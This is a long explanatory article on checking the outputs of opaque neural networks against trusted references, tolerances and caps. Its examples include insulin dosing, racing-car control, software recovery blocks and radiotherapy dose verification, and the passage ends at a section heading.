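# Output validation and restricted outputs as controls for opaque deep learning models

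## How can a model be controlled if its reasoning cannot be explained?

Deep learning builds a computer program by training it on examples instead of having a person write the rules. The resulting program, called a deep learning model or deep network, turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers set during training. Deep networks can read scans, steer vehicles and write text, but usually not even the engineers who trained a network can explain why it gave a particular output.

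Two controls limit the harm from a wrong output without requiring an explanation of how the model produced it. *Output validation* tests the output before or after use, usually by comparing it with something that people have independent reasons to trust. *Output restriction* limits outputs to a set that people have chosen in advance.

A network that recommends insulin doses illustrates both controls. People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to inject or infuse it. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the healthy glucose range as 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). According to the paper, too little insulin damages blood vessels, eyes and kidneys over time and can end in coma, while too much can kill within six hours. In an automated system, a sensor reports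 glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Several research groups have tried deep networks as the algorithm.

### Why the weights do not give a reason

Even a small neural network can be hard to interpret. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues trained several controllers to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car using laser range readings. One controller is linear. It multiplies each of 271 readings by its own weight and adds the results, so each weight shows how strongly its reading turns the wheels and in which direction. Another takes only nine readings but passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. With one offset per unit and a single steering output,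 the network has 4,865 adjustable numbers. None of them has a fixed meaning, because the effect of one reading depends on which units output zero, which in turn depends on all the other readings. Networks in practical use, as Musau and colleagues note, can have millions or billions of such numbers, and methods for proving properties of networks have mostly not scaled to that size.

So the opacity is not secrecy. Every weight is open to inspection. Carter, in *Imagine This*, takes a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that bear on explaining its output. On this view opacity lies between a model and a person, and it can shrink as people learn more. Carter also borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, between knowing the rule that a system follows as a whole, knowing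 how its code carries out that rule, and knowing what happened in one particular run. The makers of an insulin network have the code and can record every multiplication in a run. What they lack is the rule that training produced. An *opaque model*, for practical purposes, is one whose individual outputs nobody can trace to reasons that a person can check. (Whether users need such reasons at all is in dispute, and Carter thinks that well-chosen constraints can justify relying on a model without them.)

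The insulin research illustrates this problem. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes a day in which a network set the insulin doses for one simulated adolescent. Many of the doses made sense. The network gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising fast in the afternoon, little at night, and none when glucose fell too low at around seven in the evening. But the doses did not always match the glucose readings, and they had no clear direct relation to what the patient had eaten. Some of the odd doses may have been good ones, but there is no way to tell from the record.

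If an ordinary dosing formula gives too much insulin, a clinician can find the faulty term, correct it, and work out which other patients the same fault affects. The clinician can also predict errors, since a formula with no term for exercise will overdose people who have just been running. But when a neural network gives a wrong dose, the clinician cannot trace it to a faulty term or tell which other inputs would cause the same mistake. Retraining the network may shift thousands of weights and alter doses that were right before.

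### One dose, from input to fallback

The *output space* of the insulin network is the set of all doses it is able to give. The *permitted set* is the part that the surrounding system allows, say zero to five units. A *known-good reference* is a value, case, calculation or rule that people trust independently of the model, and here a short formula can serve:

reference dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

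The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose. In a hypothetical but typical case, glucose is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120, the correction factor is 40, and one unit is still active from an earlier dose. The formula gives (240 − 120) ÷ 40 − 1, or two units.

The network receives the sensor readings and gives a dose. The restriction, a cap, then replaces any dose above five units with five. Next, a *monitor*, the component that applies the check while the system runs, compares the result with the formula's two units. It accepts the dose if the difference is no larger than the *tolerance*, here half a unit. If the difference is larger, designers can have the monitor correct the dose, for instance by moving it to the nearest value within tolerance, or reject it and switch to a *fallback*, a simpler and trusted action such as the background rate of insulin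 that the patient's doctor has already set.

The verdict can be wrong in either direction. A *missed error* is a wrong output that the check accepts, and a *false alarm* is a correct output that the check rejects. With the same glucose reading throughout, four cases can arise, the last column of course being unknown to the monitor:

| Network's dose | After the cap | Formula | Verdict | Dose the patient needs |
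|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | accept | 2.2: rightly accepted |
| 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | reject | 2.0: error caught |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | accept | 1.0, after hard exercise: missed error |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | reject | 4.0, after a meal nobody entered: false alarm |

The exercise case is also a *shared error*. The network and the formula make the same mistake on the same input, so their outputs agree and the check passes.

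Half a unit too much insulin lowers this patient's glucose by a further 20 mg/dL. That is acceptable when glucose is falling to 120 but dangerous when it is falling to 80, so a sensible tolerance would narrow as glucose falls. If the tolerance were zero everywhere, the system could only give the formula's dose, and the network would serve no purpose. False alarms can also harm the patient, as in the meal case, where the fallback gives too little insulin.

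The order of the steps also matters, because a cap applied before the monitor's check can hide a failure. Suppose the formula gives 4.8 units and the network, through a gross fault, gives 40. The cap reduces 40 to 5, which is within tolerance of 4.8, so the monitor accepts the dose. A careful design therefore records what the cap changed. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a dosing system that keeps such a record. The system plans with a neural network and forces every dose within programmed bounds. In the run analysed, the bounds altered every dose the planner proposed, so they largely determined the dosing. They did not make the result safe. The ten simulated patients spent on average 3.8% of the time with glucose too low, but the figure for the worst affected was 11.0%, and it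 rose to 37.4% when 5% of the sensor readings went missing.

Permitted doses can still do harm by accumulating. If a pump doses every five minutes, a cap of five units per dose would by itself allow sixty units an hour. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes a safety layer that instead limits the total insulin still active in the body, and suspends delivery as the estimated total nears that limit. The permitted outputs can also change with the situation. In *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, which uses a conventional controller, the upper limit depends on the time of day, the current glucose and the insulin already active.

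Huang and colleagues come close to implementing the whole path in one system, though their monitor tests a dose's expected consequence rather than its size. A second model predicts glucose levels under each candidate dose. The system rejects any sequence of doses predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL and picks the most promising of the rest. If none remains, a simple safety controller takes over. In a simulator, adult patients spent 72.51% of the time in the healthy range, a modest gain of 2.54% over the same group's baseline, with no increase in severe highs or lows. A weak point of the design is that the predicting model is itself a network, trained on data that the dosing network generated during its own training. It is therefore hardly an independently trusted reference, and both networks may make errors in the same cases where that data was sparse.

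### Checks before deployment and checks in use

Before deployment, developers can run a *known-answer test*, in which they give the model inputs whose correct outputs they know, such as past cases where specialists agreed on a dose, and count the mistakes. Once the model is in use, they can run a *live check*, which compares the output for a new, real input with a reference before the output takes effect.

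A known-answer test gives an error rate for cases like those in the test, but it doesn't show whether the dose a patient is due to receive tonight is correct. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report to NASA on flight-control programs, Melliar-Smith (1983) lists the assumptions behind testing and identifies the weakest as the assumption that the test cases are sufficient. The report adds that in many system failures, tests had triggered the fault beforehand, but nobody had recognised the result as wrong. Trained networks are also harder to test because conditions change. Musau and colleagues trained their cars on an empty track and then ran them among obstacles, where good results on the empty track are little evidence of how well the cars will perform.

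A live check covers every output the model gives in use, including those for inputs that no tester imagined. However, it has to be fast. A panel of specialists can spend a week on a set of test cases, while an insulin pump's monitor has minutes and the racing car's monitor has a twentieth of a second before the next steering command. A live check also needs a reference to compare the output against, even when nobody has seen the input before. It cannot measure how many errors it misses, because the monitor accepted those outputs as good. Developers therefore still need to test the monitor on cases with known answers to learn how often it lets errors through.

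### The same problem in older software

Programmers faced a similar problem long before deep learning, with code that people could read but that had grown too complex for anyone to be sure it was correct. In *System structure for software fault tolerance*, Randell (1975) proposed the recovery block, a structure meant to let systems survive design mistakes left in their software. Work on fault tolerance had usually focused on hardware failures.

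In the scheme Melliar-Smith describes, the system runs the main version of a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, or the routine crashes or overruns its time, the system restores the state from before the routine began and runs an alternate, preferably a simpler one, under the same test. If every alternate fails, the whole block counts as failed and the next level up attempts its own recovery. The test need not prove that the result is correct. In one of the report's examples, it accepts a sorted list if the items are in order and their sum is unchanged. This is quick to check and catches most blunders, but it would also accept 2, 3, 4 as the sorted form of 1, 2, 6. According to the report, a log of rejections will reveal false alarms, while wrongly accepted results are harder to find.

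Insulin dosing differs from this scheme because no system can restore a patient's earlier state after the pump has delivered a dose, so the check has to happen before delivery.

The report also gives a formula for the rate of errors that get past such a test. If a routine produces an error with probability *f* and the test misses it with independent probability *g*, undetected errors from a single block occur at a rate of about *g* × *f*, almost regardless of how many alternates the block has. Mistakes common to the routines and the test, such as a wrong specification, also go undetected. If these occur at a rate *F*, the total is *g* × *f* + *F*. For illustration, if *f* is one in a thousand, *g* is one in a hundred and *F* is one in ten thousand, eleven errors get through in every 100,000 runs. Ten of the eleven are shared, so lowering *g* would hardly help. Melliar-Smith expected shared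 errors to normally dominate in well-tested flight software, because validation removes the independent faults and leaves the shared ones.

NASA staff suggested a use for recovery blocks that closely resembles the later insulin system. An airline wants flight software that saves fuel and gives a smooth ride, but the simple, heavily validated first version does neither very well. Engineers could run an improved version as the main routine and keep the first version, with its validated test, as the alternate. If a neural network replaced the improved version, the system would be an opaque model with a monitor and a fallback.

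An acceptance test requires someone who can tell a right result from a wrong one. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) covers programs for which this is impractical, either because no one has the correct answer or because getting it would take too much effort. Weyuker suggested checking such programs against an independently written second program for the same task, or using partial knowledge that can expose an answer as wrong without supplying the right one. Insulin dosing has the same problem. A dose under the skin takes about an hour to reach its peak effect, and even then the patient's glucose shows only what that dose did, not what another would have done. The formula serves as Weyuker's second program, and the cap uses partial knowledge, since forty units is known to be wrong even though nobody knows the ideal dose.

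For some tasks a checker can do far better. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, studied programs that test another program's answer on a given input. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives two conditions for such a checker. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must never raise a false alarm. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must flag the error with overwhelming probability. The checker does not need to analyze the program's code to meet these conditions.

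In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) credit Blum and Kannan with drawing wide attention to result checking and describe a related method in which a program provides a proof with each answer. For example, suppose a program has to decide whether guests can be split between two tables so that no two who quarrel sit together. If they can, the seating plan is the proof. If they can't, the program can show an odd number of guests in a ring, each of whom quarrels with the next, which makes such a split impossible. Either proof can be verified with a few lines of code, however complicated the program that found it. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred algorithms that work this way, but also of many problems for which nobody has found a suitable proof. An insulin dose has no comparable proof, so its monitor has to check it against an approximate formula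 and allow a tolerance.

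## What can serve as a known-good reference?

The insulin monitor checks each dose against a formula. Designers can also use other known-good references, such as a later measurement of the true value, stored cases with known answers, an older validated system, a physical law or a second model. Some of these are available before an output takes effect and can be used in a live check, while others help only with testing. Designers also need a reason to trust each reference more than the model.

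| Reference | Available before the output takes effect? | Errors it can reveal | Main cost | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later measurement | No | Any error larger than the measurement's own uncertainty | Instruments and waiting | Calibrated instruments |
| Stored cases with known answers | Only for the stored inputs | Errors on similar inputs, and changes to the model | Establishing the answers | The people or methods that established them |
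| Independent calculation | Yes, if it is fast enough | Departures from whatever the calculation covers | Writing and validating it | Accepted theory and tests of the code |
| Older validated system | Yes, if it still runs | Differences from the old behaviour | Keeping two systems running | Past tests and service record |
| Physical law or invariant | Yes | Impossible outputs | Very little | Science or logic |
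| Second model | Yes | Errors that the two models do not share | About as much as the first model | Its own tests |

### Measurements, calculations and older systems

A later measurement usually comes closest to the truth. *Energy-Efficient Operation of Neural Operators for Virtual Sensing* (Yoo, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used measurements to test a neural operator, a type of network that predicts a whole physical field, such as the temperature across a surface, from a limited set of readings. Given readings at 32 points of a working fuel cell, the network had to predict the temperature at 292 others. Its typical error was 0.038 °C, more than three times the 0.011 °C error of a simple linear method given the same readings.

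Even this reference was partly calculated, because the cell had only 81 temperature sensors and interpolation between them supplied the full grid of 324 points. Since 65 of the sensors also contributed to the network's inputs, the 292 test points were not independent measurements.

A calculation may have to serve as the reference where instruments cannot reach, or where a measurement cannot settle the matter, as with insulin doses. Yoo and colleagues tested a second network, which predicts pressure and flow velocity inside a heat exchanger, against a program that solves the equations of fluid flow numerically. Over 310 cases, with 3,977 points in each, the average error was between 0.52% and 1.45% depending on the quantity. Trust in the program rests on the equations and on whatever tests its code has passed. However, the program is not fully independent of the network, because the developers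 built the network using cases from the same set of simulations. If the simulations leave out some feature of the real heat exchanger, the network probably does too, and the comparison will not reveal the omission. For a live check, the calculation must also finish in time, which favours a short formula over a full simulation.

An older validated system makes a good reference when the new one should give the same answers, for instance after engineers convert a network to run on cheaper hardware. It is less useful when the new system is meant to do better. In the NASA proposal for flight software, the improved version saves fuel because its commands differ from the old version's, so a disagreement between the two could be a fault or the intended improvement.

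### Physical laws and second models

Checking outputs against a physical law takes very little work, and the law holds for every input. By Newton's first law, a car at rest with no throttle stays at rest. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary networks trained to predict a car's motion can break this rule. With the car at rest and all controls at zero, the networks predicted that it would drift from its starting point over 20 time steps. A few lines of code would catch this error, but a test of average accuracy could easily miss it if the test recordings contained few stationary cars. The paper also cites earlier work in which networks modelling glucose and insulin produced predictions that could be fatal for a patient.

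A physical law rules out only impossible outputs. A predicted stopping distance can be ten metres too short for a particular road and still be consistent with Newton's laws.

Designers can cover many laws at once by using a trusted simulator that already obeys them. Sridhar and colleagues require each of the network's outputs to stay within a fixed distance δ of the simulator's output for the same input:

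largest |simulator output − network output| < δ

This turns a set of laws into an independent calculation with a tolerance, δ, that limits how far the network may depart from the simulator.

A check on a physical total can miss errors that cancel. Yoo and colleagues tried a criterion based on the total flow of fluid across one section of a porous material. A prediction that is too high on one side of the section and too low on the other can still give the right total. The total can also be the stricter test. The researchers allowed a faster version of a network to change the total flow by at most 1% of the network's existing error in that quantity, and the largest change used 77% of the allowance. The same version used only 2.6% of the corresponding allowance for the whole pressure field. A criterion should therefore use the quantity that matters in the application, since a good result on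 one quantity does not imply a good result on another.

The second model has the weakest authority of the six, because it may be as opaque as the first. Esche, Ho and colleagues, in *Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules*, tried one as a monitor for networks in official measuring instruments. Their example is a roadside speed camera, which has to tell cars from trucks, buses and motorcycles because different limits may apply. European rules require evidence of any intervention in such an instrument. The usual evidence is a hash, a short code computed from the software or, in this case, from the network's weights. Even a slight change to one weight changes the whole hash, so the hash shows that someone has altered the network but not whether the alteration matters.

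The researchers therefore trained a second network on the first one's answers and measured how often the two agreed. The monitor would give a warning if agreement fell more than 3% below its initial level. When they replaced the first network with one trained on a different task, which included recognising birds and horses, agreement fell below 40% and the monitor gave a warning. It gave no warning when the replacement had twice as many neurons per layer but was trained on the same task. This was arguably correct, since the task had not changed, but the monitor also missed gradual changes.

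This monitor is a reference for how the network used to behave, but it is little help in judging whether the network is right. Its training answers included the first network's mistakes, so both can give the same wrong answer. A second model trained on separately collected data with checked answers would be better, although it could still make some of the same errors.

### How known-answer tests work

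Specialists can label past cases for a known-answer test, but sometimes it is easier to choose the answer first and then build a case that has it. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, describes a project that did this for coordinate measuring machines, which locate many points on an object and use software to calculate its shape. Laboratories normally check an instrument by measuring a certified object. The project replaced the object with "golden" data sets, generated from ideal measurement results. For example, one could choose a cylinder with a radius of exactly 10 mm and calculate points on its surface. Correct software must then calculate a radius of 10 mm from those points.

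The choice of cases depends on the purpose. A random sample of real inputs gives an estimate of the error rate in use. A collection of rare and difficult inputs will probably expose more faults, but its error rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Detecting tampering requires inputs whose outputs change easily, even if those inputs would never occur in practice.

Cases used to measure accuracy must stay out of training, because a network can reproduce the answers to its training cases and still be wrong on new ones. Removing exact duplicates isn't always enough. The fuel-cell recording, for example, contains one set of readings per second, so a random split would put almost identical readings into both the training and the test data. Yoo and colleagues trained on the earliest part of the recording and tested on the last 15%, leaving out a minute at the boundary. They also trained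 a new network for this test, because the published one had been trained on a random split.

Test cases can influence a model without entering its training data. If developers build twenty versions and keep the one that does best on the test, that version's score is partly due to luck. The usual remedy is to choose between versions using one set of cases and report results on another. Similarly, if a team fixes each failure and reruns the same cases until none fail, it has shown only that the model now passes those cases.

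Repeating the test can reveal later changes to the model. Cryptographic software routinely repeats such tests. The requirements in Mozilla's *VE 09* include a known-answer test of every approved cryptographic function at power-up, which fails if the output differs from the known answer. According to a source-code comment in Android KVM, the rules require only one test case per algorithm. One case can be enough because a mistake in a cipher's code usually changes the output for nearly every input. A neural network, however, can be right on one scan and wrong on the next with no fault in its code, so a single case is almost no evidence of accuracy. A few cases can still show that someone has replaced or damaged the network.

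*VerIDeep* (2018) applies the method to a network hosted by a cloud provider, where the customer who uploaded it can no longer inspect its weights. An attacker might alter the network, or a dishonest provider might compress it. The customer can send inputs to the cloud and compare the outputs with those of the original network.

Ordinary inputs may not reveal a small change to a network's weights, because a photograph that the network firmly classifies as "truck" will probably stay in that class. *TamperNN* (2019) therefore compares ordinary inputs with three alternatives. One method generates random inputs far from real data. Another changes the original network's weights at random and keeps the inputs whose classifications change most readily. A third constructs inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the class. The customer has to keep all such inputs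 secret, since a provider that recognised them could answer them with an intact copy of the network.

The interval between tests also matters. In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues altered a network's weights while it was in service. The network sent 16 replies, all wrong, before a periodic check compared its outputs with stored answers. A guard that checked the weights for changes before each request stopped the altered network from sending any replies.

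### Comparing every byte with a retained output

The strictest known-answer test allows no difference in output. Yoo and colleagues wanted to make neural operators use less energy without changing their predictions, so they saved the complete outputs of a designated run and compared later runs with them byte by byte. Before a new copy of the network could enter service, it had to process each of eight stored inputs twice. Every value had to be finite and match byte for byte, including the sign of a zero.

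The saved outputs have to be outside the system under test. To show why, the researchers flipped a single bit in a network's output after the system's own runtime checks had passed. Those checks included settings, the identity of the weights and the format of the output. The system returned the altered output under all three ways of running the network, and only the external byte comparison detected the change.

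The comparison works only for inputs with saved outputs. In one series of service tests, all 142,551 replies matched, but the requests came from a fixed bank of inputs. In a real plant, each observation is new and has no saved output, so the same flipped bit would get through unless another check caught it.

Comparing a system with itself cannot replace a known-good reference, because the system can repeat the same altered output. In another experiment, researchers temporarily restricted the memory available to a network's software. The software switched to a different method of calculation and could keep using it after the memory became available again. The new outputs were identical on every run, but in one test 524,014 of 524,288 values differed from the original output. In a related set of 24 trials, comparing two runs of the network missed every disagreement with the original.

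The reference should also stay fixed. Suppose an insulin network originally gave a dose of 2.0 units for a test case, and an updated version passes if its dose is within half a unit of the reference. An update that gives 2.4 passes. If 2.4 then becomes the reference, the next update can give 2.8 and pass too, although it is now 0.8 units from the original. Yoo and colleagues keep the original reference for this reason. The speed-camera monitor instead continues to train on the network's new answers as long as agreement remains high enough, which helps to explain why it misses gradual changes.

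Exact comparison can produce many false alarms. When the researchers moved the heat-exchanger network from a workstation to a small embedded computer, all 310 outputs differed in their bytes, but the largest increase in error relative to the fluid simulation was about nine millionths of a percentage point. They therefore saved a new set of reference outputs on the embedded computer. Such a step has to be justified by something other than a byte comparison, and here the justification was the comparison with the simulation.

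A perfect match also doesn't make a prediction accurate. One network in the study, a model of fluid layers sliding past each other, matched its saved output byte for byte in all 42 replies of a test, but its predictions were worse than assuming that nothing would change from one step to the next. The researchers could not fully establish how to decode that network's outputs, so the fault may lie in the decoding rather than the network.

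### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model gives a wrong output in a fraction *p* of cases. If the test cases are independent random draws from the inputs the model will receive in use, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass all 300 cases less than one time in twenty, so passing them all gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

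The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean result to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one of 300 cases fails, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

An insulin pump that doses every five minutes gives 288 doses a day, so a failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost three wrong doses daily. At 1 in 10,000, there would be one about every five weeks. But testing for that lower rate takes 30,000 cases, and if a specialist needs ten minutes to establish the right dose for each, that is 5,000 hours of work.

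One patient's pump produces 30,000 readings in about 104 days, but consecutive readings are so similar that they are worth far fewer than 30,000 independent cases. Taking many readings from the same few patients is therefore a poor way to save effort. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so the count starts again after retraining.

By the same calculation, eight cases without a failure only bound the failure rate at 31%. Eight were enough for Yoo and colleagues because they were looking for changes in how the network ran, and a change such as the altered weights affected every output they examined. A fault that affected only rare inputs could still go undetected, and they do not claim that agreement on the stored cases guarantees agreement on all others.

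The assumption most likely to fail is that live inputs resemble the test cases. Suppose an insulin network gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of ordinary cases but in 20% of cases after hard exercise, and that all 300 test cases come from patients resting in a hospital. The network has about a 74% chance of passing them all, in which case its developers would report a failure rate below 1%. If one case in ten at home follows hard exercise, the actual rate there is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is twice the reported bound, and the rate after hard exercise is 20 times the bound.

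Adding a few exercise cases only loosely bounds the failure rate after exercise. If 30 of the 300 cases follow exercise and all 30 pass, the failure rate within that group could still be as high as about 10%. To bound it at 1%, the developers would need 300 exercise cases, and another 300 for every other group they want to cover separately.

To detect a change in the patients, developers need fresh cases, such as a regular random sample of live inputs for which specialists later establish the right answers. Rerunning the old test will not reveal the change, because an unchanged network gives the same answers to the same stored cases.

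## How many errors does comparison with a reference catch?

Much of the best evidence on this question comes from radiotherapy. Before a hospital treats a tumour with radiation, planning software sets how the machine will aim and shape its beam, and calculates the dose each part of the body will receive. A second program then commonly recalculates the dose from the same plan. Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues describe independent verification of the dose as a mainstay of quality assurance in *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*.

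Most studies of this check used plans from conventional software, whose formulas people can inspect. The same check works on a network's plans, but networks may make different kinds of errors, so the catch rates may differ.

### From a difference to a decision

The designer of a live check has to choose a measure of difference, set a tolerance on it, and decide what happens to an output that fails. An insulin dose can be compared by subtraction. A radiotherapy plan gives doses at many points, and subtracting point by point can mislead. At the edge of a tumour, the dose may fall steeply within a few millimetres. Miften, Olch and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* that a shift too small to matter to the patient can produce a large difference in dose there.

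The gamma index deals with this by also looking for a similar dose nearby. For each point in one set of doses, the software goes through the surrounding points in the other set and finds

γ = the smallest value of √[(distance ÷ distance tolerance)² + (dose difference ÷ dose tolerance)²]

The point passes if γ is 1 or below, the rule given in *A modified gamma evaluation method for dose distribution comparisons*. Suppose the tolerances are 2 mm and 3% of the highest dose in the plan. If that highest dose is 2 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation), the dose tolerance is 0.06 Gy. At one point the second program calculates 1.50 Gy, and the plan gives these doses at and near the same place:

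| Distance from the point | Planned dose | Difference from 1.50 Gy | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.40 Gy | 0.10 Gy | √(0² + 1.67²) = 1.67 |
| 1 mm | 1.47 Gy | 0.03 Gy | √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 |
| 2 mm | 1.54 Gy | 0.04 Gy | √(1² + 0.67²) = 1.20 |

The smallest value is 0.71, so the point passes, although the two doses at the point itself differ by more than the tolerance.

The result for the whole plan is the percentage of points that pass. *A comprehensive site-specific analysis of patient-specific quality assurance* (Manna, Singh and Das, 2025) restates the limits recommended by Miften and colleagues. With tolerances of 3% and 2 mm, at least 95% of points should pass, and clinics should act on a result below 90%. Between the two limits, staff look for a cause, such as a measurement error or a change in the machine. A clinic can usually wait while they investigate, unlike an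 insulin pump. Below 90%, according to Oncology Medical Physics' *IMRT Quality Assurance*, staff either make a new plan or accept the old one because of the patient's circumstances.

A single percentage does not show where the failing points are. They may be scattered harmlessly through muscle or concentrated in the spinal cord. A fixed dose tolerance also does not suit every part of the body. In the example, a point that should receive 0.30 Gy could receive 0.36 Gy, a fifth too much, and still pass. *Breaking bad IMRT QA practice* treats this use of one tolerance for the whole plan as the main deficiency of the gamma index. An alternative is to compare the doses received by particular structures, each with its own tolerance. Miften and colleagues give the example of 3% for a tumour and 10% for some muscle.

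### What a looser tolerance costs

Even two good programs rarely agree exactly, so a tolerance has to allow for ordinary disagreement. Suppose that correct doses scatter around the reference in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, and that a certain fault adds 4% to the dose. The error rates then depend on the tolerance as follows:

| Tolerance | Correct doses rejected | Faulty doses accepted |
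|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 16% |

Loosening the tolerance from 2% to 3% removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through about seven times as many faulty doses. The right choice depends on how serious the consequences of a missed error and of a false alarm are. A better reference eases the trade-off. If the scatter were half as large, a tolerance of 2% would give fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 correct doses and fewer than one missed error per 10,000 faulty doses.

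Small changes in tolerance can also have large effects in practice. From 2001 to 2011, an American quality-assurance centre sent hospitals a phantom, a model of a human head and neck with radiation detectors inside, and asked them to plan and deliver a treatment to it. According to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*, 82% of 1,139 treatments met limits of 7% in dose and 4 mm in position. With a dose limit of 5%, only 69% would have passed, and about 140 more treatments would have failed.

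### What reviewers find among the flags

Suppose a model gives 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

The check reduces the error rate among accepted outputs from 1% to about 0.1%, but only 90 of the 585 flagged outputs (about 15%) are wrong. If a specialist needs ten minutes to review each flag, the reviews take 97.5 hours, and 82.5 of those hours are spent on correct outputs.

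Reviewers who find nothing wrong in five or six flags out of seven may start approving flagged outputs too quickly. If they wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five, another 18 errors get through, bringing the total to 28, most of which the check had caught.

A more accurate model makes this problem worse. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the same check flags about 509 outputs, nine of them correctly. The reviewers have almost as much work as before and find a tenth as many errors.

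If the check caught 99% of errors instead of 90%, the share of flags that mark real errors would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share from 15% to 48%, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. A designer who wants reviewers to take flags seriously should therefore usually reduce false alarms first.

### Tests with known errors

To measure both kinds of mistake, researchers need plans they know are wrong. Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck*, took 30 clinical head-and-neck plans from Pinnacle, a conventional planning program, and made 30 faulty versions. Some had wrong tissue densities or left part of the body out of the calculation. Others used the wrong type of beam, or a slightly inaccurate mathematical model of the right one. A version counted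 as faulty if at least one dose on a list of important doses changed by 2% or more. In half of the faulty versions, a dose to the target changed by more than 5%.

The researchers recalculated every plan with a second program, RadCalc, and compared the results by the gamma index and by the largest deviation in the doses to the target. They also delivered the original plans to a cylindrical phantom lined with detectors and compared the measurements with the doses calculated for each version. For each method, they chose the threshold that best combined catching faulty plans with accepting sound ones.

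| Method | A plan fails if | False alarms, of 30 sound plans | Missed errors, of 30 faulty plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation, gamma index (2%, 2 mm) | fewer than 89.6% of points pass | 1 | 16 |
| Recalculation, target doses | the largest deviation exceeds 1.5% | 9 | 4 |
| Phantom measurement, gamma index (2%, 2 mm) | fewer than 91.1% of points pass | 9 | 7 |

The two recalculation rows use the same second program and the same plans. Changing only the measure of difference and its threshold reduced missed errors from 16 to 4 but raised false alarms from 1 to 9.

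The target doses were the better measure overall, and their advantage did not come only from a stricter threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is commonly used to compare checks across all thresholds. It is the chance that a check rates a random faulty plan as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. The AUC was 0.86 for the target doses, 0.80 for the phantom and 0.68 for the gamma index on the recalculated doses.

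Half the plans in this test were faulty, far more than a clinic should expect. If 1% of 10,000 plans were faulty and the same error rates held, the target-dose check would flag about 3,060 plans, of which fewer than 3% would be faulty. The gamma check would flag about 380, of which 12% would be faulty, but it would miss 53 of the 100 faulty plans, compared with 13 for the target-dose check. These projections are rough, because the gamma check's one false alarm in 30 good plans is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same plans they used to count the mistakes, which tends to make the checks look more accurate than they are. On seven new faulty plans, the gamma check missed five and the target-dose check missed one.

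The methods missed different errors. The phantom has the same density throughout, so copying a plan onto it removes any mistake about the density of the patient's tissue. In one plan with such a mistake, 91.9% of points passed on the phantom, just above the threshold, but 35.7% passed in the recalculation. A recalculation cannot detect a fault in the treatment machine. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation and phantom QA*, a conference abstract by Wegener, Abu Rashed and Razinskas from the same project, reports that the phantom and the target-dose check together missed only one error and raised no more false alarms than either method alone. That result also depends on thresholds fitted to the test plans.

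Faults that arise naturally may be harder to detect than ones that researchers insert. Kry's *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* used 337 treatments that hospitals had planned and delivered to a head-and-neck phantom like the one described earlier. Detectors inside the phantom supplied the true result, and 18 of the treatments had failed. An independent recalculation flagged 72% of the failures. The hospitals' own measurements, judged by common clinical criteria, flagged 6%, or one of the 18. The 2019 journal version of the study found that neither method detected modest errors well.

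### How strict a check can a clinic afford?

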